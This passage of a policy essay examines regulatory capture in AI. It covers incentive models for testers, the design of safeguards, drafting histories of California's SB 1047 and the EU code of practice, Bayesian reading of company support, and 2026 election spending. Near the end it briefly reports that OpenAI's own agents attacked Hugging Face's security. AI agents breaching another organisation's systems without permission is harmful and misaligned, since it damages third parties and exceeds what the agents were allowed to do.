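g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

Here g is the government's payment, and r_l and r_h are the regulator's profits from poor and good tests before that payment. The chance that poor tests catch an unsafe company is p_l. It is squared because two companies compete in the model, and the regulator must catch both to keep the payment. If poor tests catch nobody, any payment above $10 million works. If they catch half of all unsafe companies, the payment must exceed $13.3 million.

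Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy more successful rivals. Bounties hardly changed anyone's behaviour. With vigilant incentives, many, though not all, regulators invested in good tests where companies would otherwise have taken excessive risks. The incentives also sometimes slowed companies down when the risk was low enough that society would have preferred speed.

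The model assumes that the government can force companies to take part and always discovers what a regulator missed. If the government discovered only one failure in four, a regulator with no real tests would expect to keep $9 million of the $12 million, while a careful one would still earn only $2 million. The payment would have to exceed $40 million to make good tests worthwhile. The model also assigns regulators to companies, so it leaves out the danger that companies will look for a lenient one. A government that wanted to use vigilant incentives would need its own testers and probably a system for assigning regulators.

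### Public agencies that need the industry

Public testers can depend on the industry too, because the people who understand frontier models best often work for the developers. SB 813 requires the state agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors can correct one another's claims about what is feasible, but they may all prefer cheap tests.

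Britain and the United States created AI safety institutes (both since renamed) in 2023 and staffed them with people who could test models themselves. Neither began with the legal power to demand access to a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American institute access through voluntary agreements in 2024. An institute that relies on such agreements has to worry about losing access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report. The European Commission depends less on developers' goodwill, because the AI Act lets it demand information from developers of general-purpose models and carry out its own evaluations.

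Officials may also go easy on a company because they hope to work there. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and coauthors found in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who left for private law firms had on average been tougher enforcers than their colleagues.

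A patent applicant wants the examiner to grant the patent, while a law firm wants to hire a lawyer who has won hard cases. AI evaluators are more like the patent examiner if the developers they test are also the most likely to hire them later.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

**Assignment and pooled funding.** The Gujarat experiment provides the best evidence for assigning auditors and paying them from a pooled fund, though it tested these measures only in combination with other changes. A state could collect $2 million from each of ten developers, spend $16 million on ten audits and use the remaining $4 million to repeat two of them and run the scheme. Assigning auditors would be difficult at first, because few have the skill and security to examine a frontier model.

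**Licensing and re-checks.** Gujarat's experience suggests that a licence does little if nobody inspects the auditors' work. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States reported more problems if an American oversight board could inspect the auditors' work. Auditors must not know in advance which audits the board will inspect. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle the case.

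**Cooling-off periods.** The patent study suggests a reason for officials and auditors to wait before joining a company they have judged. But experts may refuse to work for an agency if they can't return to the industry afterwards. A wait of six or twelve months, perhaps paid, would deter fewer of them than a ban of several years. There is less evidence on how well these waits work than on the problem they address.

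**Rule-making power.** An agency that can update its rules can close gaps that legislators left. Under AB 1405, for example, the state agency may adopt further standards on auditors' independence, so it could try to restore the 12-month wait that legislators removed. But it might not be able to apply the wait to licensed accountants, because the law treats those who follow their profession's independence standards as meeting its own. Rule-making power also gives companies another chance to lobby.

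**Published reasons and court review.** Carmakers had long resisted a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and in 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew it. Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the safety agency had not properly explained its decision. The agency issued a new rule the following year. Courts could act because the agency had to give reasons and insurers had both the right to sue and the money to do it. Companies can use the same right to delay rules that protect the public.

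**Rights for public interest groups.** In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a public interest group should see the same information as the agency, take part in its negotiations with companies and have the same right to prosecute. They called this tripartism. A company would have to win over both the agency and the group, and other groups could compete to replace one that became too friendly with the company.

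American workplace safety law includes a weaker version of tripartism, which lets a workers' representative accompany the government inspector. David Weil found in 1991 that unionised workplaces received more frequent and more thorough inspections, though this may partly reflect other things unions do. In AI, the group would need security vetting, and the law would have to stop competitors from funding it. SB 813 falls well short of tripartism because it requires the agency to include AI engineers in its working groups but to consult consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate".

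An expiry date forces legislators to review how a law has worked. From 1976 about three dozen American states adopted such reviews for many of their agencies, but about a dozen later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much time. An expiry date also lets companies get rid of a law just by blocking its renewal. Expiry dates suit special privileges, such as an antitrust exemption, better than basic safety duties.

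### When a government uses safety powers as a weapon

Strong enforcement carries the opposite danger, because a government with the power to suspend a reckless developer's licence could also use it against a developer whose chief executive criticised the president. In 1972 President Nixon told aides that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing the licences of its television stations. Challengers, some of them his supporters, then contested two of the licences, and the company kept them only after a long and expensive fight. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views on guns.

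Anthropic made a similar complaint in 2026. After it refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon said a supplier could not dictate how the military lawfully used a product. Anthropic sued, calling the label retaliation. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. If companies needed a general licence to release AI models, officials would have far more influence over them than the Pentagon had through its power over military purchasing.

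Several safeguards against capture also limit this kind of abuse. The law can define the danger in terms that outsiders can test, apply the same test to comparable models and make officials publish their reasons. In an emergency, officials may need to stop a release before a hearing, but the order should expire within weeks unless a court extends it. Auditors need similar protection, because a government could punish a company by removing the auditor it relies on. AB 1405 gives auditors written notice and a chance to contest their removal, but SB 813 leaves the procedure for withdrawing approval to the agency.

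Assessors can check for this danger by adapting the sponsor swap. They imagine each enforcement power held first by an administration they trust and then by one they don't, and note which clauses they would want to rewrite.

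## Tracing how industry shaped the text

The drafts of AB 1405, California's law on AI auditors, show that legislators deleted the 12-month wait before an auditor joins a developer it has audited, but they don't show why. A developer or an audit firm may have lobbied for the deletion, or a legislative lawyer may have thought the wait unenforceable. Even if a company did ask for it, that is capture only if the change made the law worse for the public. An assessor therefore has to find out who asked for a change and whether it harmed the public.

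### Where insiders say influence happens

Companies do much of their lobbying in private, so Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked people who had seen it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 anonymous interviews they held in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other experts, most of them American. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

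Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding and access to computing power, came up in 10. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more data than their opponents.

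Most of the experts feared weak rules or no rules, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of the three, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not believe the industry had captured American AI policy.

The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The counts show how many experts considered a method important, not how often it worked. None of the experts currently worked for the developers, so none could give the companies' own account of a meeting.

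### What a count of news stories can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify industry influence. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to sponsoring conferences, and looked for them in 100 news articles.

The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a set that experts had collected because the stories concerned capture. The other 75 were published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. A search for those periods returned 24,629 results. From these, the team kept Reuters stories with words such as "OpenAI" or "antitrust" in the title, judged 181 of them relevant, and sampled 75.

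The study found 249 instances of the mechanisms in 100 articles. Two people read each article, and before they compared notes, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had marked none in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped anything they couldn't agree on. Another team using the same list might well have reached a different total.

The results also depended on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' selection but 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. The revolving door, in which people move between government and industry jobs, appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. These percentages don't measure how often companies lobby, and neither group can include a meeting that no journalist heard about.

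Some of the mechanisms are not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. One of the most common was disregard for existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, but a company that breaks a law has not changed it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their list is most useful as a reminder of where to look for it.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

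Public comments leave a much better record than meetings. A US federal agency that proposes a rule must normally publish it, invite comments and consider them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and used a language model to find the sources cited in the remaining comments.

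Comments from businesses contained fewer citations than other comments did. We would expect the opposite if companies won by overwhelming officials with technical information, as one theory of capture holds. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did.

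Many organisations cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of these citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. An official worried about self-serving evidence should therefore look at the particular organisation, not just at whether it is a company.

Citations are an imperfect measure of information, because a developer may know things nobody has published. One unpublished test result could matter more to an official than fifty references. The study also couldn't measure the comments' effect, since many of the agencies' requests have not led to rules.

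A comment that an agency quotes may still have had no effect on the rule. Tran and colleagues describe research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment they rejected to show a court that they considered it.

### Safety work as an argument against rules

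Companies can also influence a rule through their safety research. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that techniques meant to make AI safer can help a company avoid existing laws or steer new ones towards voluntary standards. When California was considering an AI safety bill in 2024, Amodei wrote that legislators should not be too prescriptive early on because the science of testing models was so young. OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should help to develop such tests. Google told the EU that technologies for protecting privacy would make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets.

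All three statements may be true, but a company that invents the tests also becomes the authority on whether its models are safe. It can then argue that those tests make a law unnecessary. Yew and Judge explain how this argument could serve a company, without claiming that the techniques fail or the companies are insincere. Their explanation is not evidence that the argument persuaded any official.

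An assessor can learn more from what the company would accept in place of the rule it opposes. A developer may say that tests are too immature for the law to require a pass mark, but propose a different rule under which it would publish its results for three years so that legislators can set a pass mark later. A developer that can't describe any evidence that would justify a requirement is in effect asking for no rule.

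### How to compare the drafts

An assessor who wants to trace a clause can work through five steps:

1. Collect every dated version of the text.
2. Collect the letters, comments, lobbying disclosures and meeting records from the same period.
3. Match each change to requests that came before it, and list the requests that legislators refused.
4. Find out who else asked for the same change, and who opposed it.
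5. Judge whether the change helped the public, the company that asked for it, or both.

The refused requests matter because a company that asks for enough changes will get some of them by chance or on merit. Suppose a developer makes 20 requests and wins ten, but consumer groups also supported eight of those ten. The requests that consumer groups opposed are a better test of the developer's influence. If it won two of those and lost nine, legislators were mostly not taking its side.

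Lobbying disclosures help show when companies lobbied but reveal little about what they asked for. American lobbyists must report every quarter which bills they worked on, which parts of government they contacted and roughly how much money was involved. They don't have to say what wording they wanted, or even whether they supported the bill. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024, but that covered everything it lobbied on, including children's safety and privacy. A Public Citizen count cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them.

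Comparing drafts won't reveal a company's influence if it persuaded officials of its approach before they wrote anything, because the first draft will already contain what it wanted. Agenda-setting, the method Wei's interviewees mentioned most, works this way. An assessor can partly make up for this limitation by comparing the first draft with what companies had already published. SB 53, for example, requires safety frameworks of a kind that Anthropic and OpenAI had written for themselves in 2023. The resemblance is a reason to ask which other approaches legislators considered, but it doesn't prove that the companies steered the law, because legislators may have copied a practice they thought was good.

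### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 is a good bill to practise on because much of the argument over it took place in public letters. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take precautions against disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen them.

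The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists three advocacy groups as co-sponsors of the bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and names the trade group Chamber of Progress among the opponents. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would fail to meet its own goals and hold back investment. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies fought even this narrow bill "with all their might".

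Anthropic took a middle position. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "Support if Amended". The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that it wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes, in place of enforcement before any harm occurred. In mid-August the committee passed the bill with these main changes:

| Change | Who had asked for it | Likely effect |
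|---|---|---|
| The attorney general can seek penalties only after harm or when danger is imminent | Anthropic | Protects developers and weakens deterrence |
| A nine-member board replaces the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic wanted the division gone | Developers face less oversight, and the state gains fewer experts |
| False safety statements bring civil penalties, not criminal ones | Anthropic and start-up investors | Protects executives, at little cost to the public if fines are high |
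| Developers must take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" | Several opponents | Gives courts a familiar but looser standard |
| The bill exempts anyone who spends under $10 million adapting a model | Start-ups and open-source developers | Spares small firms, but misses any dangerous change that is cheap to make |

The link between request and change is unusually clear. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed", and he named Anthropic among those whose concerns he had addressed. The company didn't get everything it asked for. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between its own and the original. Legislators had refused, for example, to drop a requirement that cloud companies check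 who was buying enough computing power to train a covered model. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain.

The change to penalties is the hardest to defend as good for the public. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a developer $20 million and raises the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm is $50 million, so the test is worth running. But a developer with only $10 billion can lose no more than that in court, so its own expected loss is $10 million and it will skip the test. If it also faces a $40 million penalty before any harm occurs, and officials have an even chance of noticing the skipped test, its expected cost rises by $20 million and running the test becomes cheaper.

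Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change. Nobody knew which tests worked, so officials might have punished a company for omitting a useless one. The amended bill still let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. Whether the change harmed the public depends on how good the state's judgement would have been, and the amendments also removed the office that might have improved it.

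Critics outside the companies were still unconvinced. A letter of 19 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), welcomed the added flexibility and clarity but said substantial problems remained. Not all the critics in Congress were disinterested, since Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, represents part of San Jose, in Silicon Valley.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so his stated objection can't be the whole explanation. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties, and he may have thought that heavy duties needed a more accurate threshold.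 He may also have listened to the companies that opposed SB 1047. California's public records law exempts the governor's correspondence, so an assessor may never find out what his full reasons were.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The European Commission published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025.

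The clearest change was to the treatment of large-scale discrimination, which the first two drafts listed among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The March draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider. Birhane and colleagues say the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. That describes the March draft better than the final code, which tells developers to consider fundamental rights when they identify risks but still leaves discrimination off the compulsory list.

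Developers had good opportunities to ask for the change, including their own workshops with the chairs, which campaigners complained gave them privileged access. But the drafters also had a legal reason to make it, because the AI Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and a small, cheap model can discriminate too. To establish that the industry caused the change, an assessor would need written comments on the December draft in which companies asked for it, and some sign that the chairs had not already planned it. Anyone can request such documents under EU law, though the Commission may withhold or redact them.

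Industry's influence on the AI Act is easier to trace. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves, according to documents that *Time* obtained. Google and Microsoft urged the same. Legislators agreed, but gave developers of such systems separate duties that were not in the original proposal. The French company Mistral hired Cédric O, a former minister, who lobbied for looser rules. France, Germany and Italy then argued for self-regulation, but the final Act kept binding duties. In 2023, 77 per cent of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. An assessor who looked only at that figure or at the lobbying would have expected a weaker law.

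### Which cases meet the standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss require evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, that the industry intended this shift, and that its efforts plausibly succeeded. None of these cases meets all three requirements.

| Case | Did the text move towards the industry? | Did the public lose by it? | Did the industry cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's weaker penalties | Yes | Probably | Yes, on Wiener's own account |
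| SB 1047's veto | Yes | Disputed | Possibly |
| OpenAI's 2022 request | On one point | Doubtful, given the duties added later | Partly |
| Mistral's lobbying | A little | Disputed | Possibly |
| Discrimination in the EU code | Yes | Probably | Unproven |

The weaker penalties in SB 1047 come closest to capture. To complete the case, a critic would have to show that developers who face penalties only after a disaster skip tests worth running. The bill never took effect, so nobody can observe how developers would have responded to it. Even if the critic were right, this would be weak capture at most, because the amended bill might still have been better for the public than no law. Anthropic was also not acting for the whole industry, since its largest competitors wanted the bill to fail.

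The veto could still be a case of corrosive capture that left no usable record. A critic can fairly say that the industry tried hard to stop SB 1047 and benefited when the bill failed, but not that this proves why Newsom vetoed it. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture are often premature while the debate is still going on.

### When officials need the industry's help

Defenders of industry participation say that officials can't write good AI rules alone. Few people outside the leading developers have trained a frontier model, and a legislator who never talks to those developers might demand a test that doesn't exist. In a survey cited by Tran and colleagues, former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Excluding companies would also leave officials unaware of costs that the public will eventually pay.

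*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues similarly for letting each developer write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. Developers have more information and expertise than regulators, so they may be better placed to choose precautions. But the paper also warns that officials who rely on developers this way may build less expertise of their own, and that judging a safety case leaves more room for favours than checking compliance with a fixed rule. Officials with less expertise would need the industry's help even more the next time.

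Dickinson points out that the companies that supply this expertise have interests of their own. Useful facts and self-serving advice often come from the same person. The former congressional staffer in Wei's study recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who knew about cybercrime. They mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

Officials can get facts from developers without letting them decide the rules. They can ask a developer how long a test takes, then decide for themselves how long the law should allow. They can also ask a competitor and an outside evaluator, and publish all the answers. If three developers say that a test takes six months and an evaluator has done it in six weeks, officials know which claim to examine before they write a deadline into the law. This only works if the government employs people who can understand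 the answers, and *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* recommends building such technical expertise in government and civil society. Companies already help fund some technical advisers in Congress, and an adviser paid by a developer is poorly placed to check that developer's claims.

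## What the sponsor's support or opposition adds

In the last step, the assessors treat the sponsor's name as evidence about the rule. How much it adds depends on how much more or less likely that company would be to support a good rule than a bad one.

### How far support should move a verdict

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. A rule that is as likely to be good as bad has odds of 1 to 1, and a rule with an 80 per cent chance of being good has odds of 4 to 1. If "good" means that the rule leaves the public better off than the baseline, then

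odds after the news = odds before × P(support | good) / P(support | bad)

P(support | good) is the probability that the company would support the rule if it were good, and P(support | bad) is the probability that it would do so if the rule were bad.

Suppose an assessor thinks a rule is equally likely to be good or bad, then learns that a company backs it and that it would raise the company's profits. Suppose also that the company would back such a rule with probability 0.6 if it were good and 0.8 if it were bad. The probability that the rule is good then falls from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent (odds of 0.75 to 1). That is some reason for suspicion, but much less than critics assume when they treat a company's support as proof of capture.

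Now suppose a rule would cost the company money. The company would support the rule with probability 0.3 if it were good and only 0.05 if it were bad, since a company has little reason to support a useless rule that also costs it money. Support multiplies the odds that the rule is good by six and raises the probability to about 86 per cent.

The same figures show what to conclude if the company doesn't support the rule.

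| | Chance the rule is good if the company supports it | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would profit the company | 43% | 67% |
| Rule would cost the company | 86% | 42% |

In this example, the company's resistance to a costly rule slightly lowers the chance that the rule is good, because the company rejects most costly rules whatever their merits. Critics who take a company's resistance as proof that a rule is good are usually thinking of costly rules.

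The inputs are guesses, and the 86 per cent depends heavily on how likely the company is to back a bad, costly rule. If it would do so with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05, perhaps because the rule would cost its rivals more, its support raises the probability only to 60 per cent.

### Why the name adds little after a full reading

In the first case, support lowers the odds because it suggests a flaw the assessor hasn't found, such as an exemption that only this company qualifies for. An assessor who has already marked the rule down for that exemption would count the same flaw twice by also lowering the odds for the company's support. Suppose the text would clearly earn the company $30 million a year whether or not it made anyone safer. The company would then support it with probability 0.8 either way, so the ratio is 1 and its support doesn't change the odds.

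A company's support or opposition is still informative if the company knows or plans something that isn't in the bill's text. A developer may have tried the audits a bill requires and learned that they never find anything. It may expect the enforcing agency to have no staff, or plan to lobby for a smaller agency budget once the bill passes.

A company may also support one law in the hope of replacing it with another. OpenAI (2026), published in June, supports the state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, but wants a comprehensive federal framework to override state laws on the same risks once Congress has passed one. The plan is public, so there is nothing underhand about it, but anyone who counts OpenAI's support in favour of the state laws should also look at the federal law it hopes will replace them.

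After a thorough assessment, hidden factors usually justify a small adjustment. If an assessor gives a rule an 80 per cent chance of being good, and thinks the company would be 50 per cent likely to support it if it were good and 60 per cent likely if it had a hidden defect, then learning that the company supports the rule lowers its chance of being good to 77 per cent.

### What an interested adviser can credibly say

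A developer often supports a rule by telling legislators how dangerous its models are. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much of such advice a listener can believe. In their model, the adviser knows a fact that the decision-maker doesn't, wants a somewhat different decision than the decision-maker does, and can say anything without penalty.

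In a simple model, AI rules range in strictness from 0 to 10. The right score depends on the danger, which only the developer knows, and every score is equally likely to be right. The developer always wants a rule one point more lenient than the public needs. If legislators believed the exact score it reported, it would report one a point too low. They would start adding the point back, it would understate by more, and soon they could learn nothing from exact scores.

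The developer can still be believed if it says only whether the right score is above or below 7. Legislators then choose the middle of the range it names, 8.5 for above and 3.5 for below. If the right score is exactly 7, the developer wants 6, which is equally far from both choices. It prefers 8.5 when the right score is higher than 7 and 3.5 when it is lower, so it has no reason to lie. But if it wanted a rule 2.5 or more points too lenient, legislators could learn nothing from what it said. A vague warning from a company may therefore deserve more trust than a precise estimate, provided the company's interests are fairly close to the public's.

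Advice is more useful if the adviser can hide facts but can't invent them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this situation in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). A sceptical legislator who knows that a developer has a test report can assume the worst until the developer produces it, so the developer is better off showing even a mediocre report. A less sophisticated legislator can still reach the right decision if several informed parties want different things, because whenever the legislator is about to make a mistake, one of those parties gains by producing the evidence against it.

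This fails if every party that holds the evidence would gain from the same mistake. The two big networks of AI campaign groups fought each other in the 2026 elections, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that both promote AI and are funded largely by tech money. A legislator who heard only from them might learn a lot about state and federal powers but very little that would embarrass the whole industry.

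Economists also look for costly signals, which are convincing because they cost an insincere sender more than a sincere one. One example is a developer's agreement to pay $1 billion if surprise inspections find a hidden fault, because a careless developer would expect to pay far more often than a careful one. Writing an essay in favour of inspections is about equally easy for both. A $20 million donation costs the same whether the donor hopes to prevent a disaster or to burden a rival, so it shows how much the donor wants a rule but not why.

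### When voters know only who is behind a rule

The best-known evidence that a sponsor's name can help comes from California. In November 1988 its voters voted on five rival proposals on car insurance and lawyers' fees, all long and technical. Insurers, trial lawyers and consumer groups spent about $80 million on the campaigns.

The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), he reported that voters who knew little about the ballot proposals, but knew which ones the insurance industry favoured, voted much like voters who knew the proposals well. Voters who knew neither the proposals nor the industry's position voted differently from both groups.

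Lupia did not randomly assign which voters knew the industry's position, so those who knew it may also have followed the campaign more closely. He measured whether people voted like well-informed voters, but those voters may have been wrong about which proposal was best.

Lupia's result is compatible with Cohen's experiments, in which students had a description of a welfare plan but relied on a party label instead. Many of Lupia's voters had little else to go on, so the industry's position gave them information they lacked. They also had a fair idea of what insurers wanted and how it differed from what drivers wanted. Israelis who rated a peace plan lower because it was attributed to an adversary were using a less reliable guide to what the plan contained.

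A sponsor's position is harder to interpret on AI rules than on the insurance ballots, because the leading companies disagree with one another and few voters could say what each would gain from a particular clause. A voter with two minutes in a polling booth should still use the sponsor's name as a guide if they know its interests, but someone advising a legislature has time to read the rule first.

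### What the companies say and what they pay for

A company's spending can help an assessor interpret its statements. OpenAI's statements have changed more than once. By 2025, Altman had moved away from his call for a licensing agency. In February 2026, Birnbaum wrote in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied aggressively against state safety rules.

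On 9 September 2026 OpenAI changed its position again. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would cover only the few laboratories that build the most capable models. He also endorsed four California bills, admitting that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them, and said the company had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

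Stanciuc (2026) comments in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Two of OpenAI's requests fit that description. It wants developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that violates human intent) and to pass an alignment evaluation before deployment. Lehane says OpenAI already did both for its newest model, Astra. A law requiring both would add little to OpenAI's costs and could add more to a competitor's, so OpenAI's support resembles the first Bayesian case.

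Another of OpenAI's requests is closer to the second case, because it would place more of a burden on OpenAI itself. Companies would have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models breach without permission. OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before the request, so OpenAI knew it might have to meet this duty.

OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the four California bills, because the legislature had already passed them. The governor signed two of them that same week. If new capabilities changed OpenAI's mind, an assessor in 2027 should find it still supporting strict rules, including when the public is less worried and when a bill's wording can still change.

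The table compares OpenAI with three other developers and with the investors behind Leading the Future, the largest network of campaign groups that favours light regulation.

| | Public statements | Positions on bills | Spending around the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asks for mandatory federal safety rules | Opposed SB 1047; now supports SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315; wants a full federal framework to override state laws on the same risks | The company is not among the named donors to either network; its president and his wife gave $50 million, half of it to Leading the Future |
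| Anthropic | Wants governments able to block dangerous releases | Backed SB 53; opposed the ten-year block on state rules; leaned towards SB 1047 after its amendment | $40 million to Public First Action, not for use in elections; $1 million from Amodei personally to its super PAC |
| Meta | Warned that California's technology bills were too burdensome | Opposed SB 1047 | $65 million to groups active in state elections, of which it took back $25 million |
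| Google | Signed the White House accord; in 2025 asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models | Opposed SB 1047 | Not among the named donors to either network |
| Investors behind Leading the Future | Their group wants one national framework | The group supports the amended RAISE Act but fought a legislator who wanted a stronger one | At least $54 million through the group |

Most of this money went to super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Freeman (2026), in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*, reports that Meta gave $45 million to a committee that can work in several states and $20 million to one for California. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes separate groups for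 Republicans and Democrats, and attributes the spending to Meta's worry about a patchwork of state AI laws. State races are also cheap to influence. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, reports that Meta received a $25 million refund in October. Meta's spending is consistent with its statements, so it adds little beyond showing how much the company cares.

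OpenAI's position is harder to judge because the $25 million for Leading the Future, a group that wants lighter rules, came from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the couple's total donations at $50 million, mostly for Republican campaigns, and those of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz at $116 million. An executive's gift is not company policy, so assessors should record it separately, but the $25 million is still a reason to read OpenAI's requests for strict rules more carefully. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman later backed out of giving the group another $25 million after an outcry among OpenAI's employees. This reduced the conflict between his donations and the company's September essay.

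### The New York primary

The sharpest contrast between words and money came in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had been the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) quotes a researcher who saw the contest as a choice between supporting regulation and opposing it.

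That description is too simple, because CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both networks accept some safeguards and that Leading the Future says it supports the RAISE Act. The group supports the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed after persuading legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties. Bores had wanted the stronger version. Someone who heard only that the group supported the law would have missed its objection to tougher reporting requirements and penalties, which the $8 million showed.

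With most votes counted, Bores had lost to Micah Lasher by about 39 per cent to 35. The result doesn't show that voters disliked the RAISE Act, or even that Leading the Future's spending beat him. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, groups that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million to support him, over twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him for his past work at the data company Palantir, among other things. Lasher had endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chances rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent the day before the vote, perhaps because the attacks made him famous. In his victory speech, Lasher said he wouldn't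 take his cues from either of the AI companies involved.

### The November results

Leading the Future won more often in November than Public First, the network that favours stricter rules, but it also picked easier races, and many of its candidates held safe seats. NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, with two races still undecided, and for 10 of Public First's 17. Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Its winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

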